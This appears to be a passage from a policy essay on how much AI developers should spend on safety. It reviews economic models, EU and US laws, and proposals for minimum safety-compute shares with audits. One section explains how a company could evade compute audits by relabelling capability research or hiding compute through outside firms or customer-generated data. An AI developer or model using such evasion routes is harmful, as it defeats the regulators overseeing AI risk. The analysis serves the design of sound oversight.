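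The result is proportional to the value of a life, the risk and the fraction removed, so the least certain of these matters most. Jones varies the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, but estimates of the risk differ far more. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. These answers concern the size of the danger, not how much priority safety should get. Even if a large majority favoured giving safety more priority, a regulator would still not know whether to require 10 percent of compute or a third.

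Estimating the best amount to spend, rather than the most that would be worth spending, requires an assumption about how quickly extra money stops helping. In Jones's main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP halves the remaining removable risk. He concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

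The 15.8 percent figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to mix its units, valuing a life in years of consumption but counting ten years' spending as if it were one year's.

Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the formula as dividing the risk by ten. The published 15.8 percent is then correct for a risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. With a 1 percent risk, the best amount to spend is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

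The survey's median estimates are above that level. With a 5 percent risk and Jones's other assumptions, the corrected formula gives 8.3 percent of GDP a year. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time from that starting point.

| Input and starting value | Lower value | Best spending, share of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending (5%) | 1% | 0% | 10% | 15.8% |
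| Part of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 0% | 80% | 13.4% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 0% | 80% | 8.7% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 0.6% | $15 million | 12.7% |

The answer depends most on the assumed risk, and serious estimates of that risk range well beyond the values shown. The answer also depends on ethics. If society also counts a future population as large as today's, valued as Jones suggests, even a 1 percent risk justifies spending about 2.6 percent of GDP a year. The two inputs for how well spending works are guesses, since nobody has tested safety spending on anything like this scale.

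One percent of GDP is more than 400 times the roughly $700 million a year that outside funders provide. Safety researchers could not use that much money soon, so most of it would have to take other forms, such as better defences against misuse or income that society gives up by developing AI more slowly.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger numbers by asking what people would sacrifice to remove the risk completely. In their model, well-behaved AI makes incomes grow by 5 to 40 percent a year. A typical person would give up about 70 percent or more of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Fast growth makes this sacrifice less extreme, because at 20 percent a year, someone who gives up 70 percent is back at their original level of consumption in six or seven years.

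Their results depend heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. In one case with 20 percent growth, society would accept a 59 percent chance of extinction for advanced AI if that value declines slowly. If it declines faster, at a rate Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, society would accept a chance of less than 1 in 100,000. The 70 percent figure is also the price of a guarantee that nobody can offer. Governments can't use it to decide how much research to fund, because the model does not include the effect of each extra dollar.

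### Legal duties without a number

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other means, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

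The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Its drafters assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. These companies must give the people responsible for managing risks enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. The Code requires these resources to be appropriate but does not set a percentage.

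An open standard can adapt to circumstances. A company that releases five new models a year needs more testing than one that releases a single model. But a regulator has to show in each case that the resources were inadequate, for instance because testers missed a deadline while waiting for chips. Anthropic's policy, which promises "sufficient resources", has the same weakness.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum amount of money, staff or compute for safety. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* describes the two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing core requirements that Congress should adopt nationally. The first requirement it lists is evaluations of severe risks.

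SB 53 could still make a later minimum easier to enforce. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute shares in the safety frameworks the law requires. Companies could later include the figures in their financial reports, where a false statement carries more legal risk.

### Can a regulator recognise safety work?

A minimum share is useful only if someone can tell which work counts toward it. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find this very difficult, because companies know far more about their own projects.

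It proposes checking whether a company publishes the work instead of judging the work's purpose. A company would have to publish the results of everything it runs on its safety compute, and nearly all the code. It could do capability research there, but its rivals would benefit without doing the work. Independent auditors would see the full records and could let researchers withhold details, such as a model's architecture, but would not let a company hide advances in capability.

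Publication weakens a company's temptation to use the required compute for capability research, but does not remove it. Once the law requires the company to spend the compute, the expense no longer deters it from choosing such research. It may then prefer a published capability project that helps everyone, itself included, to a safety project that brings it no income. It could also choose projects that suit its own chips or products better than those of its rivals.

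Openness also has drawbacks for safety research. A company will not want to use its newest methods in an experiment if it must then reveal them, so researchers may study less relevant systems. Some findings, such as a reliable way to get a model to help make a biological weapon, are dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at 5 percent, a level low enough that spending all of it on capability research would do little harm.

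The project also considers a minimum that does not require publication. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the work had helped the company's models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to allow for this spillover. This would protect secrets, but it would again require the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

### Relabelled research and hidden chips

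Even with a clear definition, a company could cheat. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors need to check that the chips they can see do the work the company claims, and that the company has no other chips doing something else.

Some of the records needed for the first check already exist. Many large companies track compute by project, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that outsiders can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or will be able to soon.

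Dean and Larsen's random sample of 30 projects gives an idea of what an audit could catch. Projects that use more compute are more likely to enter the sample. If a tenth of the compute that a company labels as harmless is really capability research, the chance that at least one disguised project is in the sample is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

If the fraction is 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent. If auditors recognise a disguised project only half the time, the chance of catching the larger deception falls from 96 to 79 percent. A sample can therefore expose large-scale relabelling but may miss a small amount. Repeating the sample every two weeks would help, unless the auditors make the same mistake each time.

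Hidden compute is harder to find because it never enters the sample. A developer could pay another company to run experiments, or have a customer use its model to generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. It thinks that harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the minimum, but it would prefer auditors working inside the company.

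Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capability research leaves less room for relabelling. But under their cap, it could discourage useful safety work that has a small spillover into capabilities, because that work would have to compete with capability research for the same 15 percent.

### Does a larger share mean less risk?

An honest company could meet a minimum compute share for safety and still achieve little. If its safety teams are short of people rather than chips, it may run bigger versions of experiments it has already done. It may also neglect safety work that needs little compute.

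A regulator could instead limit the risk itself, which the AI Futures Project considers the best system in principle. Several independent groups would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. A company could stay under the limit by moving more slowly, using safer designs or withdrawing a model that behaves badly, none of which a minimum share rewards.

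The example limit is far from safe. With three companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months, the total risk is

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%$$

A stricter limit on catastrophic risk would be better, but it would be hard to tell whether a company had met it. A company with a true monthly risk of 1 percent has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. At 3 percent, the chance is still 69 percent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of which company was safer, and enforcing the limit would depend on assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is a worse measure of risk, but it is much easier to check.

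Bengio and colleagues would require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before taking a dangerous step. Governments would set the limit on acceptable risk and employ experts to examine the argument. The requirement gives a company a reason to pay for whatever safety work the argument needs, without anyone choosing a percentage in advance. But it may lead companies to fund work that helps the next model pass and to neglect slower research on later ones.

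Another option is to require a change in spending only when danger becomes evident. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes risk thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to making AI more widely available. This avoids diverting resources unnecessarily while risks are low. But safety research takes time, so work that starts at the threshold may come too late. Gan's model, in which early safety work is worth more, supports acting sooner.

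Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues against waiting for a mature method, because developing one could take decades. He compares early risk rules to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known flaws and then improves. He is defending promises to add specific safeguards when a model reaches a specific level of danger, not minimum shares of compute. But his reasoning supports trying a 5 percent minimum before anyone can show that 5 percent is the right number.

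Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in early rules and more on how often companies revise them, and whether they list and eventually answer the open questions. For a minimum share, those questions would include how much capability research the published work contained and whether safety teams could use the extra chips. Companies could use each revision to weaken the rule, as Anthropic's critics say happened with its promise to pause. A regulator could reduce this risk by stating in advance what evidence would raise or lower the minimum.

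### Rivals under the same rule

A law that binds every frontier developer in a country removes much of the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals at home.

If two developers both give 25 percent of their compute to safety, the larger one keeps the same proportional advantage as before. The 70 percent minimum for customers would burden some developers more than others. A developer with an established product could meet it easily, while a new one with few customers might have to leave chips idle or sell its services at a loss.

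A national law also does not cover foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models and methods. If that is wrong, the rule would use up the lead sooner than planned. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* explains that the project's more ambitious proposal, Plan A, would have the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

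Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. It would reach every buyer in the country, and no one would have to decide which of a company's projects count as safety. If chips made up half of the roughly $733 billion that four American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, a 1 percent tax would raise about $3.7 billion, around five times what outside funders now provide. The tax would also make chips slightly more expensive for everyone, which can make development either safer or more dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model.
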